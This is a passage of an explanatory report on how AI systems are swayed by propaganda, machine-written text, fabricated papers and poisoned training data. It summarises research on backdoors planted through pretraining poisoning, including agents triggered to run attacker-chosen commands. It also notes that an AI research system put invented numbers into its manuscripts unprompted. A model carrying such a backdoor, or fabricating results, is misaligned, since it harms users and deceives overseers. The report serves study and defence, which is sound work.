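Audits in 2026 still produced very different figures. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them.

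*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a Global Disinformation Index study of data voids, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. "Contested" is broader than "false", so this figure isn't directly comparable with NewsGuard's 33%. It does suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect record in SearchGEO may not carry over to other kinds of question. At least seven of the ten search results in that test were genuine, whereas a data void may contain no reliable page at all.

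Reporters Without Borders asked whether chatbots give users access to Russian state media that the EU has blocked. Most do, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). This may be a legal problem, but a chatbot that accurately quotes a state broadcaster at a user's request hasn't been misled.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a larger automated audit that Greene and Shapiro published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested, especially in answers to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used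 too few questions and models.

A chatbot can repeat propaganda rarely overall but very often in data voids. Suppose that 1% of questions about the war fall into a data void, and that a chatbot repeats propaganda in 70% of its answers to those questions and 1% of its answers to the rest. Its overall rate would be only 1.7%, but someone who asked one of the data-void questions would probably get a misleading answer.

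## AI judges that prefer or are fooled by machine-written text

A program has to rank a page above others before an AI search system can repeat it. Models now make similar judgments when they recommend products, screen job applications, score other models' answers and write peer reviews. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that a detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated.

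Suppose a model has to choose between two advertisements for the same kettle, one written by a person and one by a model. If it picks the machine-written one more often than the content justifies, whichever model wrote it, it has a preference for machine style. If it favours its own writing over equally good writing by others, it has a self-preference. "Preference" here means only a pattern in the choices. If the model accepts an invented safety test because the advertisement describes it fluently and in detail, it has been fooled, which could also happen with an advertisement written by a person. Switching to another company's model might remove a self-preference, but not a preference that all models share.

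### Search rankings

Older ranking programs such as BM25 look for words that a query and a page have in common. A neural retriever compares lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the query and the page, so it can match "car repair" with "fixing automobiles".

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 reword every document in two test collections, one of scientific abstracts and one of Wikipedia passages. They mixed the copies with the originals and ran the collections' queries. On the abstracts, a neural retriever called ANCE ranked a relevant human original first for 15% of queries and a relevant machine copy first for 25%. BM25, a keyword-based retriever, ranked a relevant original first more often than a relevant copy, 27% to 21%. When a second neural model reordered BM25's top 100 results, the figures became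 20% for originals and 40% for copies.

The copies were probably not much better written than the originals. Dai and colleagues had people compare 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was which. By majority vote, the two texts were equally well written in 86% of pairs from one collection and 90% from the other. The retrievers also performed about equally well on each set of texts alone. However, the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, and 100 pairs could miss a small difference in quality.

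Later work suggests that the bias comes from how developers train retrievers. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the original result, but noticed that all the neural retrievers in it had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of queries with passages labelled as relevant. Before that training, one of them, Contriever, put the human abstract first for 28% of queries and the machine copy first for 23%. Afterwards, the figures were 24% and 31%.

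*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five that depended most on relevance labels favored machine text on every dataset, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results. Machine passages were often shorter, but the preference remained after the researchers lengthened them.

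Their explanation is that passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable than the rest of the collection and to use slightly rarer words. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will also favour machine text.

Predictability alone explains very little of this preference, so other features must account for most of it. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposed that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, but Huang and colleagues found correlations of only about −0.02 to −0.03 between a passage's perplexity and its score. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retriever's own network and found that its agreement with relevance was near chance.

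Developers can reduce the bias without knowing what those features are. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the retriever's numbers for machine passages and for their human originals. They scaled this average to length 1, called it n, and removed that component from every passage's list of numbers, v:

v′ = v − (v · n)n

If n were (1, 0), a passage at (3, 4) would move to (0, 4), so the retriever could no longer use the first number. On five datasets, removing the part of each passage's vector along n reduced the average preference for machine text by 90% in ANCE and by 33% to 52% in four other retrievers. Changing which irrelevant passages a retriever saw in training also reduced the preference, but made its rankings less accurate.

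### Products, papers and films

A model that chooses between items can show the same tendency. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2023 and 2024 describe 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each model then chose between an item with a human description and the same item with a machine description. An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), gives the instruction for products, which was to pick one for a client even if the two were more or less identical.

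To control for quality, the researchers had 13 research assistants make the same choices. If the machine descriptions were just better, people should have picked them as often as the models did. These are the shares of choices that went to the item with the machine description:

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
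| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The evidence is strongest for products, where GPT-4 reduced each human advertisement to a list of features and the models wrote from that list. For films, the models got only a title and a year, so their summaries may have contained different facts from the human ones. Only six assistants judged each kind of item, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

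Many of the models also tended to pick whichever option came first. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency could not create a preference for machine text, but it could hide one. A model that always chose the first option would choose the machine text 50% of the time, whatever the texts were like.

Yu (2025) objected in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models might be responding to style, not authorship, and that the human texts might be less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that researchers had written the abstracts and that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions. They accepted that style might be the cause, but argued that it would still be a mistake to treat prose style as evidence that a product is better. This argument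 is convincing for products such as kettles but less so for papers, because a clear abstract may be a sign of careful work.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reproduced all 75 of the study's model results from its public records. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show whether the results hold for newer models.

Tests on peer review have given mixed results on whether the preference extends to whole papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), GPT-5.5 gave machine-written papers an average score of 5.77 and matched human papers 5.44. Two human annotators judged each of the 15 pairs where the AI scores most favoured the machine-written paper. They chose the human paper 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33%. But the AI reviewers were most likely to have overrated the machine-written paper in those pairs, so the result doesn't show how people would judge the rest.

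*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found no such preference. It compared AI and human reviews of 60 papers written with AI help and 480 written without. The AI reviews were more generous than the human ones to both groups, but the gap was not significantly larger for the AI-aided papers. With only 60 AI-aided papers, the test could have missed a modest difference. The two studies also examined different things, since a paper written with some AI help may still consist mostly of human prose.

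Leniency toward weak papers, whoever wrote them, can look like a preference for machine text. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that GPT-5-mini inflated the ratings of weaker papers while agreeing more closely with people about stronger ones. Suppose a reviewer adds one point to every weak paper, and 60% of AI-aided papers are weak but only 30% of the others are. It will add an average of 0.6 points to the AI-aided papers and 0.3 to the rest, without responding to AI text. Comparing papers of similar quality avoids this problem. When *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* looked only at accepted papers, it again found no special treatment.

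### Favouring one's own output

Self-preference could matter wherever the same model writes and judges text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) studies this in job applications, where an applicant might gain by using the same model as the employer.

Counting how often a model picks its own text isn't enough to measure self-preference. Suppose model A picks its own product descriptions over human ones 80% of the time, but picks model B's over human ones only 60% of the time. If B also picks A's descriptions 80% of the time and its own 60%, A's descriptions appeal more to both models.

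Żatuchin separates these effects in the data from Laurito and colleagues. For the share of choices in which judge j picked generator i's text, the formula is:

share = overall average + effect of generator i + effect of judge j + γ (only if i and j are the same model) + error

When every model judges every model's text, the estimate of γ is the average share when models judge their own text minus the average share when they judge each other's. For A and B, both averages are 70%, so γ is zero. In the product data, the averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain this difference, Żatuchin tried all 120 ways of pairing the five judges with the five generators, and 29 gave a difference at least as large.

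Across all three kinds of item, the estimated self-preference was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would very probably have found a self-preference of five points, but could have missed one of two or three. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time. So these models all strongly preferred machine text, with little or no extra preference for their own. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest.

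A strong model that grades answers to questions may pick its own answer because it is right rather than out of self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that ordinary win rates cannot separate these two explanations. Researchers therefore compare the judge's choice with a human label, a checkable answer or the verdict of models that wrote neither text. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes the history of these comparisons.

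Better controls have reduced estimates of how much judges favour their own answers. According to Żatuchin's survey of this work, one study of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality found that eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. In another, only about half of previously reported cases passed a stricter statistical test. Judges may also favour models related to them, by roughly 3 to 12 points in several studies, so using a sibling model as the judge may not remove the bias.

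### Whether recognition causes self-preference

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. They suggested that recognition contributes to the preference. Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation: a judge gives higher scores to any text that has low perplexity for it, as its own text usually does.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested both explanations on judges that graded answers against a list of criteria. Among the answers with the lowest perplexity, self-preference was still 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no self-preference. Familiarity therefore can't explain all of it, at least for programming. Self-preference was also stronger for answers that the judge identified as its own. That fits the recognition theory,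 but a model's most typical style might make an answer both easier for it to recognise and more likely to get a high score from it.

Changing only the label on a piece of work provides a more direct test. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models judged selections, which carried no trace of any model's prose style. Self-preference was not significant after the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, but labels did change the scores. In one comparison, a judge's own selections averaged 5.16 when labeled as its own and 4.60 when falsely labeled as another model's.

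Information about authorship can therefore bias judges, but this doesn't show that they identify the author unaided in ordinary use. Other studies in Żatuchin's survey found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Hiding authors' names is an easy precaution in any case. Style also contributes to self-preference. The survey reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced it by a third to a half in *Beyond the Surface* (2025).

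### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

AI judges can also accept false claims because they are well presented. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write complete machine-learning papers about experiments that nobody had run. It invented the data, drew charts from it and wrote each paper using one of five kinds of manipulation or all of them together. Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed each paper. They saw only the paper and could not run any code.

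The researchers used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025 to calibrate two thresholds for the average score a paper needed for acceptance. The strict threshold, 7 out of 10, gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's actual 32%. At the lenient threshold, 6.67, a paper had an estimated chance of at least 50% of having been accepted by the conference.

| Manipulation | Accepted (strict) | Accepted (lenient) | Papers with an integrity concern from any reviewer |
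|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Selective comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Impressive statistical detail | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| A proof with a hidden error | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

The 82% acceptance rate comes only from AI reviewers, and no conference accepted these papers. The study had no human reviewers for comparison, and people can't easily spot invented data in a finished paper either. GPT-5 comes from the same company as the three reviewers, so some of the high scores could reflect a preference for related models' prose. Including sound papers by GPT-5 would have helped separate that preference from a failure to spot invented data.

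The reviewers often flagged a problem and recommended the paper anyway. o3 gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged for integrity concerns, depending on the manipulation. For o4-mini the range was 50% to 100%, but it flagged so few papers that these percentages mean little. Averaging the scores makes the problem worse. If two reviewers give a paper 8 and a third flags possible fraud and gives it 5, the average is 7 and the paper passes the strict threshold.

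Rewriting a genuine paper can also raise its AI review scores, even without new experiments. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) describes several studies that found this, but most of them searched for the rewrites that worked best, so they don't show what an average rewrite would do. Its own study kept every rewrite, including those that lowered the score, and found that the effect depended on the reviewing model and the kind of rhetoric.

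### Attempts to make AI reviewers stricter

Jiang and colleagues also asked the reviewers to look for fabrication as part of the review. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share of papers for which reviewers raised an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate at the strict threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The acceptance figures appear to combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the increase may have been deserved.

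When reviewing papers, o3 caught 82% of the fabricated ones but also flagged 45% of the real ones as fabricated. The other two models caught none. When asked only whether a paper was fabricated, without reviewing it, o3 caught 98% and wrongly flagged 84%. Jiang and colleagues recommend that no flagged paper be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. They didn't test this rule, and with o3's error rates it would send nearly half of genuine papers to senior reviewers.

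Models can be much better at rejecting false text in other settings. In a search experiment in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), a model kept nearly all pages with deliberately altered facts out of the top ten results, while with BM25 they took up about 19% of those places. The queries had established answers, which may have appeared in the model's training data or on the other pages. A reviewer has no such reference for a new experiment's result, so a more capable model might not do much better if it sees only the paper.

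Giving the reviewer more evidence seems more promising. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a test in which auditors looked for hidden errors of method in papers by automated research systems. On a balanced set, they were right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone, which is close to chance, and 81.5% of the time when they also had records of how the system had done the work. Such records would also help with unintentional errors. The paper describes another test in which an AI research system produced seven manuscripts, and four contained wrong or invented numbers even though nobody had asked it to fabricate results.

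## Misleading text planted in training data

Data poisoning means placing text in a training corpus to change or damage the model trained on it. The effect stays in the model even if the planted text later disappears from the web.

Poisoners can have three aims. One is to implant a specific behaviour, usually a backdoor, where the model acts normally until a trigger such as an odd string of characters appears in its input. Another is to spread a false belief, as NewsGuard thinks the Pravda network is trying to do. The third is to lower a model's general quality, so that it writes worse code or prose for everyone. Evidence that poisoning can achieve one of these aims is only weak evidence about whether it can achieve the others.

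### From a web page to a corpus

Planted text has to get through several steps before a model can learn from it. A crawler has to copy the page, and a program then extracts the readable text and discards menus and layout. Filters remove pages that are in unwanted languages or look like spam or gibberish, and another program removes duplicates.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would survive. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced real comments with planted ones on their own copies, and ran these through the tools behind Dolma 3, a public training corpus. Each percentage is a share of the pages that passed the previous step:

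| Step | Pages that pass |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules, for example on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |

Removing duplicates made no difference. Multiplying these shares gives about 0.13%, or roughly one crawled page in 750. Most of the losses after extraction would have happened without the planted text, since pages with their original comments passed the filters only 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments.

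The estimate may be too high, because the researchers posted nothing on real sites and so couldn't count comments that moderators or spam protection would have stopped. Other developers' filters may keep more or less text than Dolma 3's. Some routes into the corpus fail completely, such as automated advertisements, whose text isn't in the copy of the page that Common Crawl stores.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a separate test, Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two thirds of planted false claims. A false claim in ordinary prose looks much like a true one, so it stays in when a rewrite preserves the page's meaning.

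### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned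 document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens.

They tested whether the trigger made each model write gibberish. Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and they counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

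The researchers also resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to teach it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen rather than their share of the data.

One likely reason is that the trigger never appears in the clean data, so adding more clean text doesn't train the model to continue differently after it. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

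The experiment doesn't show that 250 pages could change a model's answer on a well-covered subject. If 250 pages placed the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, far more would still place it in Paris, and a larger corpus would contain more of those accurate pages. Getting a model to produce gibberish is also an easy goal, since almost any nonsense counts as success. False pages might have more effect in a data void, where few other pages contradict them.

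### Planting a preference

Graf and colleagues tested something closer to a belief. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor, using three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They added these to the training data of five models and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned the models as chatbots on clean data and measured again. These are the results for the smallest and largest models, by the planted share of the training tokens:

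| Model | No planted text | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, before fine-tuning | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million parameters, after | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

For the largest model, a share of 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, which raised its preference for the promoted company by 11 percentage points. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained slightly fewer tokens, 420,000, and made backdoored models write nonsense. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but it fits the idea that changing a model's beliefs is harder than planting a backdoor. Even these beliefs were probably easy to change, since the web has no settled answer to whether Citroën is better than Renault.

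### Whether further training removes the effect

At the highest share of planted text, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14% of the effect after fine-tuning, while the smallest model kept 40%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite pattern for a backdoor.

Hu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. After the clean training, it worked on 13% of test prompts for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 52% for the 1.7-billion model and 93% for the 4-billion model. They counted a prompt as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries, so the rate for a single try is lower.

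Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned models. A developer who ran only those tests would see no sign of the backdoor.

The 93% came from a trigger that can occur in normal use. With a rare string as the trigger, the same model's figure was 10.5%. Hu and colleagues also used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than in the 250-document experiment. When they used only 2,500 and the rare string, in a single training run, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts.

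Clean fine-tuning may weaken planted preferences more than backdoors because its ordinary questions and answers can change how a model compares two companies. They would almost never include a backdoor's trigger, so the model gets few or no examples of how to behave correctly when the trigger appears. Neither team tested this explanation.

Evidence on whether backdoors last is mixed. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that a gibberish backdoor survived chatbot training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their own gibberish backdoor survives chatbot training, but their other backdoor, which made the model switch to German, slowly weakened as the model was trained on more clean text.

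All these models are small by current standards. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, but they could not afford to test this. Extrapolating from models with 4 billion parameters to ones hundreds of times larger is risky, especially because commercial developers use more stages of training and different data.

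### Crawler traps and Poison Fountain

Some website owners now feed misleading text to crawlers on purpose. A crawler trap, or tarpit, answers a crawler with an endless series of generated pages that link to one another. Nepenthes, which a pseudonymous programmer released in January 2025, picks each word on its pages based on which words tend to follow the previous ones in a sample of real text. Short stretches look like English, but a full page makes no sense. A similar tool, Iocaine, serves mostly titles, links and strings of words.

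Poison Fountain, a service that began around the start of 2026, generates articles and computer code with deliberate errors. Website owners can forward a crawler's requests to it, so the crawler receives the faulty text from their sites.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced this material from the tools to public training data. They used Reddit posts to identify eight public addresses reported to be running such tools, then searched for each one in Common Crawl. The crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made trap and 14 from Poison Fountain.

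This is a tiny amount next to the billions of pages in Common Crawl. The search could find only addresses that people had disclosed, so the true number may be higher. But the developers of the tools ran all three sites, and the one independent copy of Poison Fountain on the list did not appear in Common Crawl. The study therefore found no example of an ordinary website owner getting poisoned pages into the archive.

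The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, which draws on Common Crawl, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents from two crawls. The page includes a sentence about the Red Sox playing the Dutch "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls. The researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's filters keeps about 3% of such pages, so they would expect about one to remain.

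### What corpus filters check

Three of the researchers examined 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output by hand, looking for false facts, broken logic and calls to software functions that don't exist or are used incorrectly. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the articles. One article reported a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

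They then ran the code through the public filters used for StarCoder2, a model that writes code. The filters passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Of the Poison Fountain code that passed, 65.2% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The filters check whether a file looks like usable code, not whether the program does what it should.

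The hand check covered only Poison Fountain's output. Ordinary code also contains bugs, so the check doesn't show how much worse this code is. The code in StarCoder2's training data comes from shared repositories, not web pages, so someone would have to upload the faulty code to one before it could pass through these filters.

For articles, the result depended heavily on the filter. Three public sets of filters kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's articles. The set that kept 13.0% kept only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation of similar length. It was rejecting a format that the fake articles share with real manuals, so its low figure is not evidence that it recognised the errors.

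Poisoned text from three published attacks also passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same documents. This is unsurprising, because developers designed these filters to sort billions of pages with little computation, and checking a claim or running a program takes much more. For a new or obscure claim, there may also be no reliable source to check it against.

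Zhang and colleagues suggest testing whether code works, verifying factual claims and using public disclosures to identify sites that serve poisoned text. Graf and colleagues recommend treating readers' comments separately from a page's main text and giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without an account. Knowing where text came from avoids having to judge every claim, but excluding all open comment sections would also discard a lot of honest writing.

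### The operators' reasons and the objections

Most of these tools grew out of anger at crawlers. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but some companies ignore it. The programmer behind Nepenthes, who uses the name Aaron B, says in 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* that boycotts and voting no longer work, and that people "have to start causing real pain to those above". Iocaine's developer gives a more defensive reason, saying in Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* that the goal is to help rights holders protect valuable content and stop crawlers from taking whatever they like.

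Poison Fountain's organisers have a different motive. According to Futurism, their website says they want to damage machine intelligence, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that it threatens humanity. A member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies, and that regulation can't stop a technology already so widespread.

MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by Northwestern University researchers for the public to use data as leverage against technology companies, either by withholding it or by giving them meaningless data. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her seat and to hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls during labour disputes. The hotel workers are the closer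 parallel because Parks acted openly, whereas poisoning works only if developers don't notice it.

Crawler traps may not work. Somebody who claimed to run an AI company said online that they are easy to avoid. Aaron B replied that, according to several million lines of access logs, even Google's crawler had failed to avoid them. The CISPA researchers' test supports part of this reply. Their own crawler finished an ordinary site after 395 requests, but after 1,500 requests to Iocaine it still had more than 5,000 addresses left to visit. Getting stuck wastes a crawler's time, but the developer may not train on the pages it collects. The traps also put a load on the servers that run them.

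It is even less clear whether Poison Fountain can damage a model. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project drew on research showing that small amounts of malicious data can be enough. This may be the 250-document result, which concerns a backdoor with a trigger. Poison Fountain has no trigger and aims to make models worse in general, so every correct program and article in the corpus counteracts it. Fourteen documents in half a year of crawls would probably have no measurable effect, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test this by training a model on the output.

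Researchers can measure a general loss of quality directly. For example, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) mixes gibberish into training data and compares the resulting model's perplexity on clean text with that of an unpoisoned model. The damage depended on the model's size and how far its training had progressed.

If poisoning did work, it could harm people other than its targets. TechRadar's opinion article *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues, without giving data, that the models used by hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more exposed than the big chatbots because they often rely on narrower data and fewer checks. It also argues that adding false information makes an existing problem worse, whatever the people adding it think of AI companies.

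AI systems can spread false claims that were never in their training data. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI answers falsely reported that President Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the claim partly to a Reddit forum where users invent stories for AI systems to repeat, and partly to mistakes the AI made in combining sources. An AI search system can pick up such a story from the web within days, so the incident is not evidence that the forum had changed any model's training.

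Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth also sends unwanted crawlers through a maze of generated pages, but the pages are meant to be accurate and are unrelated to the site's content. They can waste a crawler's time without teaching a model anything false. However, they add to the machine-written text that crawlers collect, which may have effects of its own even when nobody intends harm.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

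Text can also change a model without containing anything false or even relevant to the change. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their method. The researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a student model on those numbers. Although the data never mentions cats, the student sometimes starts naming the cat as its favourite animal and writing answers like "Purrfect!"

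Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a smaller open model. It generally required the teacher and student to share a base model, so that both started from the same parameters. Their explanation is that the instruction or training that gives the teacher a trait also slightly changes everything it writes, including its numbers. When a student with the same starting parameters learns to reproduce those numbers, its parameters move toward the teacher's, and it acquires the trait. A student that starts from different parameters can learn the same sequences without its parameters moving toward the teacher's.

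The effect may depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The study covers only open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A filter that looks for false or harmful statements would not catch such data, since a list of numbers contains none. But this method works only between models that share a base model, so it is a poor way to poison training data from the web. A developer who trains a new model from scratch starts from random parameters, which no earlier model shares. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes one copy of a model on text that another copy wrote.

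## Training on a web that contains machine-written text

Machine-written text can also affect new models when nobody intends it to. People use chatbots to write articles and product pages, crawlers copy these pages, and developers train the next models on the copies. If each model learns partly from the output of earlier ones, errors could build up over generations. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy model collapse.

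### How variety disappears

The simplest example uses adults' heights instead of text. Suppose the heights follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A program fits a Gaussian to the heights of M people by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those heights most probable. It then draws M new heights from the fitted curve, throws away the old ones, and fits another Gaussian to the new ones.

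The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the heights from their own sample mean. No other point gives a smaller average than the sample mean does, so the fitted variance tends to be slightly too low. The expected shortfall is one part in M:

expected variance after n generations = (1 − 1/M)^n × original variance

With 100 heights per generation, an average of about 37% (0.99^100) of the variance is left after 100 generations. Most runs keep less than this, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. The median run keeps only about 13%.

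An unbiased formula for the variance, which divides by M − 1 instead of M, doesn't prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, while the mean drifts away from the true one. A number repeatedly multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances, can shrink in a similar way. Its expected value stays the same, but one rise and one fall leave it at 0.75 of where it started, so it shrinks in most long runs.

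Variance is lost much more slowly when samples are larger. With a million heights per generation, 100 generations would remove only about 0.01% of the expected variance. Training corpora are enormous, so sampling error of this kind should have little effect on common content.

Rare content is more easily lost. If one page in a million mentions a village's old mill, a sample of a million pages has about a 37% chance of containing no mention of it. A model that could only reproduce what was in its sample would then never mention the mill, and neither would any later model trained only on its output. Real language models can write sentences they never saw in training, but they can't recover a fact that has left the data. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare content early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original data.

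Besides sampling error, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, just as a single bell curve can't represent the heights of a group of toddlers and adults. The training procedure may also produce a poor fit, even with unlimited data. The next generation of models learns these errors and adds its own.

### The experiment behind the claim

Shumailov and colleagues' paper in *Nature* made model collapse widely known. In their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and continued for nine generations.

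Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers added a random 10% of the original data to each generation, the model got only slightly worse. The two conditions aren't fully comparable, because the models given original data also trained for twice as many passes.

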